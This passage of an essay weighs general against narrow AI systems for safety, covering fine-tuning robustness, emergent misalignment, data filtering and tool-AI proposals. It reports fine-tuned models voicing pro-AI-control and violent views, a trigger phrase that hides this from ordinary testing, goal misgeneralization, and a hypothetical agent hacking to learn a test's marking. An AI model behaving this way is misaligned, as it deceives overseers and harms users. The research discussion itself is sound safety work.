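Wortsman and colleagues' repair is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the list of the original model's weights, θ₁ is the same list after fine-tuning, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.5 makes it 0.4. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. The accuracies below are for the largest CLIP model.

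| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer trained on ImageNet | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Whole network fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the original and the fully fine-tuned model, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model scored higher on both measures than either of the models it combines. Choosing the best α for each column would raise the scores to 87.1% and 77.4%, but that choice would depend on the test results, so the scores for α = 0.5 are a fairer guide.

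It is surprising that averaging the two models' weights works, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, and averaging two networks trained from different random starting points gives a model no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues think that a fine-tuned model stays close enough to its original for averaging the two to give a good model. They also found that the two models make different mistakes. When they trained only the last layer, the original was more confident on images that differed from the fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on images that resembled it, so each tended to have more influence on the images it handled better.

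Averaging also beat plain fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images from new regions and by 6.2 points on wildlife photographs from new places. The original CLIP scored under 30% on both tasks, so averaging can help even when the original model does poorly.

Another result shows that checking only a fine-tuned model's ordinary test score can miss brittleness. Two training runs that differed only in learning rate were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart in accuracy under distribution shift.

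Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification, and averaging probably depends on the fine-tuned weights staying near the original ones. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combined averaging with a different fine-tuning method and found that a middle value of α didn't give the usual improvement. It suggests this method may have moved the weights too far from the original ones.

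### Newer tests of the repairs

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* that the model pretrained on the most data isn't always the best one to specialize, even though it should be if robustness comes from broad data. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and ObjectNet, and tested it on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant and recorded the average change in accuracy.

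Before this fine-tuning, a model pretrained on 2 billion LAION images was among the best on most of the variants. Fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on the other variants so much that it did worse than models pretrained on much smaller datasets. The same thing happened to a model pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million images and one pretrained on 400 million LAION images, but not to one pretrained on 100 million. The collapse occurred only with small fine-tuning sets and only in models pretrained with CLIP's method, not in models pretrained on labelled images.

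The best method also depended on the model. For a model pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the other variants by an average of 1.3 points. Training the last layer first raised it by 2.3, averaging the fine-tuned model with the original raised it by 3.6, and averaging the original with three differently fine-tuned versions raised it by 3.9. But for the model pretrained on 2 billion images, training only the last layer worked best.

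*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite result. It compared seven ways of fine-tuning on six kinds of image, including photographs, infographics and doodles. Training only the last layer gave the lowest accuracy under shift, at 61%, while fine-tuning the whole network gave the highest, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning can do better if the pretrained features aren't very good or the shift is small. That may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't give builders a rule for choosing a method, so it is sensible to try several and compare them on data from a condition that none of them trained on.

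The question matters especially in medicine, where hospitals often have few labelled scans. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) used anatomix, a model pretrained on synthetic 3D scans so that its features change little from one type of scanner to another. They fine-tuned it to outline structures in one kind of scan, then tested it on another kind. The table gives the Dice scores from this test.

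| Change between training and test | Ordinary network, scans only | anatomix, fully fine-tuned | anatomix kept frozen, plus scans and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT to MRI, abdominal organs | 57.4 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| New type of MRI, brain tumours | 38.9 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| CT to MRI, brain arteries | 24.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Mild to severe heart disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| Different phase of abdominal MRI | 25.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
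| New hospitals, prostate | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

Fine-tuning anatomix gave no advantage over an ordinary network on four of the six shifts, and on brain arteries it was much worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary network has about six times as many weights, but starting from stable features didn't guarantee a stable result. Fine-tuning reinforces whatever works on the training scans, including shortcuts that fail on a different scanner.

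Diaz and colleagues' own method keeps anatomix frozen and trains a new network that receives both the scan and anatomix's stable features. With ordinary training, the new network relies mostly on the scan, because that is enough to do well in training. They therefore randomly blank out some of its inputs at each training step, so that it sometimes has to work without the scan and learns to use the features as well. Using the features alone gave inconsistent results, since the scan contains details that the features lack.

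This result is less favorable to fine-tuning than Harsy and colleagues' radiology results, in which the pretrained model kept its advantage under shift. But the shifts differ, and several that Diaz and colleagues tested are more drastic than a change of hospital. Diaz and colleagues' method and weight averaging both keep the original model's knowledge in some form in the finished tool, which may be why they hold up better than plain fine-tuning.

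### Fine-tuning leaves most other abilities in place

Fine-tuning a language model to answer tax questions makes it better at them but doesn't necessarily remove its other abilities, so the model may not become the narrow tax tool its builder might expect.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) investigated what fine-tuning changes inside a language model. They studied 18 models, each adapted to 17 tasks that test knowledge and reasoning. They mainly used LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each input, they compared the model's internal activity before and after adaptation, then split the difference into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied between inputs.

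Most of the change was the same whatever the input. With only that constant part, the models retained 85% of the improvement on average.

They then trained the constant part directly, learning a single list of numbers for each layer of the model and adding it to the model's activity on every input. Average accuracy was 62.0% before adaptation, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the constant addition. On one small model, LoRA needed 9.2 million new numbers and the constant addition needed about 40,000.

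A push that is identical for every question can't contain the answers, so if the model answers one question "yes" and the next "no", the original network must have worked out the difference. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that adaptation mostly brings it out. Consistent with this, the constant part preserved less of the improvement (74%) when the model had to apply an arbitrary cipher or look words up in an invented table, which no pretraining could have taught.

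Gröger and colleagues didn't test whether the adapted models could still do unrelated tasks. But LoRA and a constant push leave the original weights untouched, so anyone who has the files can remove the addition and get the general model back. Full fine-tuning alters the original weights, but it changed the models' activity in much the same way, with nearly as much of the change shared by all inputs.

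Image models can also seem to lose an ability that they have only stopped using. Hwang and colleagues cite work by Mai and colleagues (2024) on models fine-tuned on only some of their categories. Accuracy on the missing categories dropped, mostly because of badly scaled scores in the last step. A correction after training recovered much of the lost accuracy.

This matters less for a classifier with two possible outputs, because users can't ask it for anything else. A bank's assistant or a coding tool produces free text, so if the builder has relied on fine-tuning to make it narrow, someone who gets around that training may find most of the general model still there.

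### Narrow training can change behaviour widely

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on everything else. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported an alarming case of this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples, all about programming, in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

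They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended violence or fraud, and others said that AI should control people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better estimate of how often the problem would come up. The effect also appeared in other companies' open models, though it was usually weaker.

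The controls help to show what caused it:

| Fine-tuning data | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw hidden from the user | Misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on the selected questions |
| Secure code | No misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it to teach a security class | No misalignment |
| Examples that train the model to accept harmful requests | Much less misalignment on these questions, but far more harmful requests accepted |

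The teaching control is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the reason for writing it, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the behavior. The last row shows that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, so their safety training hadn't simply worn off. Yet they volunteered disturbing opinions when asked something harmless.

In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but almost never without it, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

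Later work offers an explanation. A model pretrained on a large part of the web has learned to imitate many kinds of people, including careless and malicious ones. When it is then trained on thousands of examples of code with hidden flaws, becoming a bit more like someone who wants to harm the user is a simpler way to fit them than learning a rule that applies only to code. In the teaching examples, the writer is helpful, so the model doesn't need to change in this way.

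*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, supports this. They looked inside affected models for patterns of activity that could explain the behaviour, and found one associated with villainous or toxic characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

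*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models were misaligned up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A companion paper by several of the same researchers, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a single direction in one model's internal activity that accounted for much of the behaviour. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. This fits Gröger and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning mostly gives every input the same push, since a push that makes a model's medical advice worse would also affect its answers about politics.

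These experiments used deliberately bad data, and most narrow fine-tuning uses good data. But bad data can also be used by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own support conversations without noticing that the staff in them often mislead customers. The results are a reason to test a fine-tuned model on topics far from its task, and to measure more than its task score.

An ordinary specialist is unlikely to have this problem. An ImageNet classifier trained on mislabelled plates becomes bad at recognizing plates, but it only outputs image labels, so the training can't change any opinions it expresses.

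### Leaving abilities out of the training data

If abilities are hard to remove after pretraining, a developer can try not to teach them at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to produce models that know little about biological weapons, even if someone downloads the models and tries to teach them.

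The researchers built an automatic filter to remove documents about dangerous topics in biology from the pretraining data. It flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then judged many of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers compared models trained from scratch on the filtered data with models trained from scratch on the full data.

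The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on test questions chosen as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but they matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the safeguard by training the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Safeguards added after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much training.

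The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general skill of reading a text and answering questions about it. A filtered model connected to the web may therefore need a separate safeguard on what it can look up.

Removing a subject from the training data works only if the model can't infer that subject from the remaining data, so here the developer wants brittleness. The weather model that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast them. That failure is dangerous in weather forecasting, but a developer trying to filter out a subject would count it as a success.

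The earlier results about coverage suggest that filtering out one subject is likely to be less effective if related subjects stay in the training data. Training CLIP without drawings more than halved its accuracy on them but didn't remove the ability, and training on related styles made sketches easier to recognize. Models that had seen more photographs also needed fewer drawings to catch up, so a broadly trained model might need less of the missing material to recover a filtered ability, though drawings and biology may not behave the same way.

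Facts that follow no pattern should be the easiest to keep out of a model. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of confabulation implies that a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. An ability that combines common skills is harder to exclude, because the model may learn each skill from harmless text. The results of *Deep Ignorance*, which come from models with 6.9 billion parameters, may also not carry over to much larger future models, because better reasoning could help those models fill gaps that the smaller ones can't.

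The Arc Institute and its partners used the same approach with Evo 2, a biological model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. Because they planned to publish the model, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. In their tests, the model did poorly on those viruses, as they intended, but well on other kinds of DNA.

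In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues reported that further training partly undid that safeguard, restoring some of the missing ability. Since anyone can download Evo 2, its developers can't prevent such training. The exclusion is still a barrier for people without the necessary data, equipment or expertise, but it shouldn't be the only one. It also makes the model less useful to researchers who study those viruses to treat or prevent disease.

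A developer who keeps a model on its own servers has more control, because outsiders can't fine-tune it without permission. They can still supply missing information in a prompt, as in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, so the developer would need to monitor what people send.

### Broad in conditions, narrow in tasks

Filtering removes a few subjects from a model that learns about almost everything else. A builder can instead include only the variation found within the job, as with Anatomix. Diaz and colleagues chose Anatomix partly because its features stay stable across scanners, which comes from training on synthetic scans with many different appearances. It has seen no web pages, so it can't write an email or a computer program, and no one has to remove those abilities.

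Diaz and colleagues also compared anatomix with nnInteractive, a medical model trained on far more real scans. The features of anatomix changed less from one type of scan to another, and it gave better results on four of the six tasks. For this job, the right kind of variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

The domain foundation models for radiology and weather follow a similar plan, with broad coverage of one field. The plan works best when the builder can list the likely changes in conditions, such as new scanners, hospitals and patients. It is harder to apply to a job like answering customers' letters, where the inputs could span almost all of ordinary language. A tool for that job probably needs a general model's knowledge of language, and its builder would have to limit what it can do by controlling its permissions, outputs and training data.

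## Does the robustness evidence favour general systems over narrow ones built for safety?

The robustness evidence supports training a tool on varied data, but it is a weak reason to give the tool many abilities. Broad pretraining reduces some errors when conditions change, but developers can often get this benefit without building a system that does everything. They have other ways to handle unfamiliar inputs, such as passing them to a person. Accuracy tests also don't measure the harm a system could do with abilities its job doesn't require.

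### The argument for generality

The safety case for general systems has four steps:

1. Narrow systems fail on inputs unlike their training data.
2. These failures are dangerous when the system does something important, such as reading scans or driving a car.
3. Broad pretraining makes the failures rarer.
4. So people who care about safety should prefer general systems to narrow ones.

Research on CLIP and similar models supports the third step most directly. Radford and colleagues took CLIP's robustness as a sign that zero-shot tests represent a general model's abilities much better than the usual tests represent a specialist's. A specialist's score often overstates its ability because the test resembles its training data. If a general model's score falls less after deployment, a safety engineer who chooses it gets fewer errors and a better estimate of how many to expect.

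Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, that many methods for making models robust work only against a narrow range of shifts, while pretraining is a general-purpose way to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. Two of them, Ananya Kumar and Rohan Taori, led the studies of fine-tuning and effective robustness described earlier. Generality matters for safety because developers rarely know which shift is coming. Training a model on blurred pictures may not help much if it later has to handle pictures taken from an odd angle.

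Broad knowledge could also help a system avoid actions that people would object to. Eric Drexler is best known in this debate for defending narrow AI services, but his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests training models on news, history, fiction and law to predict which actions people would approve of. Other systems could then check their plans against these predictions. A hospital scheduling program that knows nothing about people might cancel an urgent operation to save ten minutes, and a model with broader knowledge would be more likely to flag the mistake. Drexler notes that such a model could judge only the consequences that a plan predicts, so it could miss an unexpected side effect.

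The argument is reasonable, but step 4 doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3 without further assumptions. One is that a developer has to build a general system to get the benefits of broad data, and the tumour classifier and the radiology models are counterexamples to this. Another is that a general system's other abilities don't add more risk than its robustness removes.

Step 3 also has exceptions. Xie and colleagues warn that foundation models may not help with spurious correlations, such as the link between polar bears and snow, or with changes over time.

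Other critics doubt that today's general models are reliable enough. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), argue that strong benchmark results are not evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that current systems fall short on dependable generalization. This is a good objection to the claim that AGI has arrived, but a weaker one to step 3, which only requires general models to fail less often than specialists.

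Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the three authors, went further at an event in December 2025. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that "you can't really align" large language models, partly because they lack models of how the world works. He pointed out that they still make things up after people tell them not to. How often they do so varies a lot between models, as the tests of factual recall showed, so developers evidently have some control over it. But a hospital or power company might need a far lower error rate than any model has reached. Marcus thinks AGI could eventually deliver what language models haven't, so he isn't defending narrow systems for their own sake.

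Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software in Waymo's driverless cars, has a related complaint about the company's competitors. He told Axios that better AI isn't enough to deploy cars safely at scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He thinks that relying on a single "end-to-end" AI system introduces risks, and that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying this, because newer rivals hope that smarter models will let them catch up, but its cars have also driven 200 million miles without a driver.

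### What defenders of narrow systems propose

Drexler wants developers to build many separate AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would have a limited purpose and limits on its resources, its abilities, and the side effects it may cause. One of his examples is software that drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Together, the services could eventually do anything people want, including developing new services. He sees little practical reason to build a self-directed general agent, because people want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every skill.

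He also thinks separate services would be easier to control. Developers could do several things without understanding a model's internal workings:

- limit the information it receives
- make the model smaller, so that it can hold less knowledge
- restart it from a saved copy, so that it doesn't accumulate information between jobs
- train it only on material relevant to its task
- test each component separately and reuse the ones that work well

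Independent systems could also check each other's work, but this only helps if they have different weaknesses, which developers can't take for granted. Three Go programs built by different teams lost to the same trick, and several chemistry models gave similar, uninformative descriptions of unusual molecules.

Drexler thinks a service can do a narrow task and still have broad knowledge. His main example is machine translation. A good translator has to know something about sport, chemistry and history, and Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A single network with 278 million parameters, which did nothing but translate, learned 12 language pairs and did almost as well as the best networks of the same size trained on one pair. The robustness evidence therefore supports his proposal in one respect, by giving developers a reason to train each service on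 broad data.

The example is less reassuring now than it was in 2019. Drexler describes a translator as a function that turns text into text, but this is also true of a chat assistant, whose text can be a computer program or a threatening letter. Google's translator was limited because its developers trained it only on translation. A translator made by fine-tuning a general language model probably keeps most of the model's other abilities, as Gröger and colleagues' results suggest. Drexler acknowledges "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects that people will eventually build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, and that advanced services would make this easier.

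The physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that narrow systems can be brittle but still prefers them to AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), he argues for stopping the development of AGI and superintelligence and building what he calls tool AI instead. The chapter *Engineering the future* divides systems by whether they are autonomous, general or highly capable. Aguirre is least worried about systems with only one of these features, such as a bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go program AlphaGo (capable). He thinks systems with two need much more care, and he would ban building any system that has all three to a high degree. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger, since both can kill someone but the tiger also has its own aims.

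Aguirre writes that narrow systems may fail on some unusual cases or have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. He answers that developers can choose from many designs between totally narrow and fully general, and can also combine several components, each far short of AGI, into a system that people can monitor.

AlphaGo is an example of a system that is easy to control but probably not very robust. It can only choose moves in a board game, which makes it easy to control, but attackers have beaten other superhuman Go programs with strange strategies. A builder can use robustness evidence to estimate how often a system is likely to make a mistake, while Aguirre is mainly concerned with what happens when it does and whether people can stop it.

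Aguirre wants developers of systems that act on their own to provide a guarantee, which he defines as a probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defines tool AI as AI that people can control, and would similarly ban the release of any system without a quantitative safety guarantee. Companies would have to provide the evidence, as they do for aircraft and medicines.

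Robustness tests can't easily provide such a guarantee. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive uses without a failure. For less than one failure in a million, the number rises to about three million. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and realistic conditions are easier to sample for a machine that inspects one kind of bolt than for an assistant that anyone can ask about anything.

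Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually do better than testing. A developer might prove, for example, that people can always shut a program down. He says such proofs are possible now for short programs and simple properties, and that AI could help extend them to more complex ones. He also suggests proving things about a wrapper, an ordinary program that surrounds an AI system and limits what it can do. If this works, it could make general models safer too, so it isn't an argument for narrow models in particular.

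Tegmark's broader concern is that people will lose control of AI. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that the United States shouldn't race China to AGI, because the only winners would be machines. Evidence that general models cope better with unfamiliar photographs or prompts doesn't answer this concern. If a system had harmful aims, coping well with change would probably help it evade people's attempts to restrain it.

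It is also unclear whether anyone would pay for narrow systems. The forum post *Bounded AI might be viable* claims that the biggest AI companies aren't interested in systems whose limits make them safe, because they think AGI is the best way to get the benefits of advanced AI. But Google DeepMind developed a model specifically for cyclones, so large companies do build narrow tools when these work well, even if safety isn't the reason. Another forum post, *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, argues that we don't have to choose between a risky future with AGI and a disappointing one without it. Aguirre admits that avoiding AGI would delay some medical advances, which he considers a real loss. He thinks it is worth accepting because people could still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely.

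### Counting errors

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison depends on where people use a system. Suppose a company classifies 10,000 inputs, of which 5% are unlike anything in the specialist's training data. The specialist gets 4% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones wrong, while a general model gets 7% and 25% wrong. The 35-point gap on unfamiliar inputs is a little smaller than the gap between an ImageNet specialist and CLIP on ObjectNet.

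- The specialist makes 380 errors on the 9,500 familiar inputs and 300 on the 500 unfamiliar ones, or 680 in total.
- The general model makes 665 errors on the familiar inputs and 125 on the unfamiliar ones, or 790 in total.

The general model is much less brittle, but it makes 110 more errors. Its advantage applies to one input in 20, while its disadvantage applies to the other 19. If u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the two models make the same number of errors when:

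0.04(1 − u) + 0.60u = 0.07(1 − u) + 0.25u

This gives u = 0.03/0.38, or about 7.9%. Above that share, the general model makes fewer errors.

The company could also add a gate that checks each input and passes suspicious ones to a person. Suppose the gate catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs but also stops 5% of the familiar ones by mistake. The person receives 450 unfamiliar and 475 familiar cases, 925 in all. The specialist handles the rest and makes 391 errors, 361 on familiar inputs and 30 on unfamiliar ones.

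Alternatively, the company could send the 925 cases to the general model, which would get about 146 of them wrong. The total would then be 537 errors with no human review, fewer than either model makes alone. Google DeepMind's monitors for cyberattack requests use a similar arrangement.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Errors, specialist alone | Errors, general model alone | Errors, specialist with gate | Cases the gate sends to a person | Errors if the general model takes those cases instead |
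|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 456 | 718 | 382 | 585 | 439 |
| 5% | 680 | 790 | 391 | 925 | 537 |
| 10% | 960 | 880 | 402 | 1,350 | 659 |
| 20% | 1,520 | 1,060 | 424 | 2,200 | 902 |

The fourth column leaves out the reviewers' mistakes. If they got 2% of their cases wrong, they would add about 19 errors in the 5% row. With the same gate, the general model would make about 644 errors at 5% unfamiliar inputs, still more than the specialist, because most of its errors are on familiar inputs that the gate lets through.

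The case for the general model is stronger when nobody knows what share of inputs will be unfamiliar. Depending on that share, the specialist's error rate could range from 4% to 60%, and the general model's from 7% to 25%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome should prefer the general model to a specialist without a gate. With the gate, the specialist would get between 3.8% and 6% of all inputs wrong, but in the worst case it would pass 90% of them to a person, so the company would have automated little of the work.

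### Counting harm

These totals weight all errors equally. In many jobs, errors on unfamiliar inputs are worse because those inputs include rare emergencies. Suppose an error on a familiar input does 1 unit of harm and an error on an unfamiliar input does 10. With 5% unfamiliar inputs, the specialist does 380 + 3,000 = 3,380 units of harm and the general model does 665 + 1,250 = 1,915. The general model does less harm whenever an unfamiliar error is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a familiar one. This is the best reason in the example for choosing a general model.

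The specialist with a gate still does better, with 361 + 300 = 661 units of harm. If each case passed to a person adds 1 unit for time and delay, its total rises to 1,586, still below the general model's.

But the harm from a general system can also depend on abilities unrelated to its task. Suppose the general model is an agent that can send messages and change records as well as classify inputs, and that one in every 1,000 of its errors leads it to do something far outside its job, causing an extra 5,000 units of harm. Its 790 errors would then add 3,950 units on average.

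| Assumption about harm | Specialist alone | General model | Specialist with gate, plus 1 unit for each case sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error does 1 unit | 680 | 790 | 1,316 |
| Errors on unfamiliar inputs do 10 units | 3,380 | 1,915 | 1,586 |
| The same, and one in 1,000 of the general model's errors does 5,000 more | 3,380 | 5,865 | 1,586 |

The first row shows that when errors are cheap, a gate can cost more in reviewers' time than it saves by preventing mistakes.

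The last row depends on a rate that is very hard to measure. If one in 1,000 of the agent's errors leads to a disaster, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 45% chance of containing no disasters. A company could run a careful accuracy test, see 790 minor errors and conclude that the agent was safer than the specialist.

Removing the agent's ability to send messages and change records would avoid most of this extra harm and return the expected total to about 1,915, well below that of the specialist without a gate. This is a good reason not to give a general model permissions its job doesn't require. In this example, most of the danger came from what the model could access rather than the breadth of its training.

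Drexler's proposal for models of human approval suggests another kind of gate. He thinks it should be easier to predict whether people would be concerned about a decision than what they would decide. A system could therefore ask a person when the stakes look high, even if the input looks ordinary. In the example, this would catch some serious errors that a check for unfamiliar inputs would miss.

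### Skill with the wrong aim

Goal misgeneralization is harder to measure by counting errors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The program learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

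The reward was correct, but the training data were consistent with two aims:

1. In every training level, "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same actions and the same reward.
2. Training therefore gave the program no reason to prefer the intended aim.
3. The program learned something closer to the second aim, which was enough to do well.
4. When the coin moved, the two aims required different actions, and the program followed the wrong one.

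In another of their games, the program had to use keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned rewards. The training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. In levels with plenty of keys, the program kept collecting keys it didn't need.

*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behaviour. In one experiment, a program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed it anyway and lost points, whereas a program that stopped working would have lost none.

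They also tested Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. They gave it example sums with missing numbers, which it had to ask the user for before answering. When they then gave it a sum with nothing missing, it tended to ask an unnecessary question first. The model could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to always ask something.

These failures can be worse than a plain breakdown because a more skilled system does the wrong task more successfully. Suppose the delivery robot that learned to look for green doors has to deliver 100 parcels in a town where none of the right doors is green. A clumsy robot that gets stuck on 60 trips leaves 40 parcels at the wrong house, and its owner will probably notice that it keeps getting stuck. A robust robot that gets stuck on 5 trips leaves 95 parcels at the wrong house, and its driving looks fine. A test that only measured how well the robots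 drove in a new town would rate the second one higher.

The same could happen with a more capable system. Suppose an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test has learned to aim for a high score by any means. It might break into another company's systems to find out how the test is marked, and the better it is at hacking, the more likely it is to succeed.

Goal misgeneralization doesn't clearly favour narrow systems, though. The CoinRun program was extremely narrow and still learned the wrong aim. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the program ran past it much less often. This resembles the coverage explanation for CLIP's robustness. Varied data can rule out a wrong aim if it includes cases where the right and wrong aims lead to different actions.

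A developer of a general agent has far more possible aims to rule out, and may not be able to think of all the situations in which they differ. A general agent could also do more harm with a wrong aim. The CoinRun program could at worst miss a coin, but an agent with access to a company's email and files could skilfully do the wrong thing to its customers. The experiments show that robust skill isn't evidence of the right aim, so step 3 of the argument for generality covers only some of the failures that matter for safety. They don't show whether general models learn wrong aims more often than specialists.

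### Problems with gates and narrow tools

The gated specialist did well in the example partly because its gate was good. If the gate caught only 10% of the unfamiliar inputs while still stopping 5% of the familiar ones, the specialist would make 631 errors instead of 391, not much better than the 680 it makes without a gate. Real gates can be this weak, as Li and colleagues found when they tried to flag pictures of dogs. Attackers can also target the gate, as the experiments on CLIP showed.

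A gate also needs somewhere safe to send difficult cases. A clinic can usually wait an hour for a radiologist, but a car that meets something strange on a motorway can't wait for a person to review it. The car needs a fallback such as slowing down and pulling over, which is itself a driving task that the system may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Handling unfamiliar inputs well is much more valuable in jobs like this, so the case for broad training is stronger.

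Reviewers may also have too little time, and the gate could then lose most of its value. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rises from 5% to 20%, the number of cases passed to people rises from 925 to 2,200. Suppose the staff can review only 1,000 and let the specialist decide the other 1,200. It would get about 598 of them wrong, bringing its total to 1,022 errors, almost as many as the general model's 1,060.

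This kind of change is normal. In the example, if the share of unfamiliar inputs started at 5% and rose by one point a month, it would pass the 7.9% break-even point in the third month. A comparison that was accurate when the company bought the specialist would then be wrong. The company could retrain the specialist on the new inputs, but only if someone was checking for the change.

General models also need checking after release. Yang and colleagues note that foundation models typically learn from a fixed collection of data and may need further adaptation. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes keeping a foundation model robust as more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a finished one. For example, a model's inputs can change because people ask different things once they get used to it. A general model probably gives its owner more time to notice a problem because its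 performance tends to fall less, but a single test before release is not enough for either kind of system.

Users can also cause the shift themselves. Suppose a clinic buys a model that looks for pneumonia in adults, then starts using it on children because it has nothing else. Nearly every input is then unfamiliar, even though the model hasn't changed. A general model might do better here, although people may be more tempted to use it for jobs it does badly. Aguirre lists inappropriate automation among the risks of tool AI, including uses in which AI does a worse job than people. The developer of the clinic's model could reduce this risk by having the software check a patient's age before it gives an answer.

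Narrow systems can be dangerous even when they work as intended. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help someone find poisons as well as avoid them. Aguirre worries that companies will use AI to produce content designed to keep each person watching, and Drexler gives similar examples of harmful services that people welcome. Aguirre also warns that when developers release a powerful model for anyone to modify, people can probably remove its safeguards. None of these dangers comes from brittleness, and greater robustness could make some of them worse.

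Services that are safe individually may also be unsafe together. Drexler says that researchers need to study how interactions between services could produce the kind of behaviour people fear from a single agent. For example, one service might write advertisements, another choose who sees them, and a third measure sales and send the results to the other two. Each has a limited job, but together they might learn to target people with gambling problems. Testing each service separately, on familiar or unfamiliar inputs, probably wouldn't reveal this.
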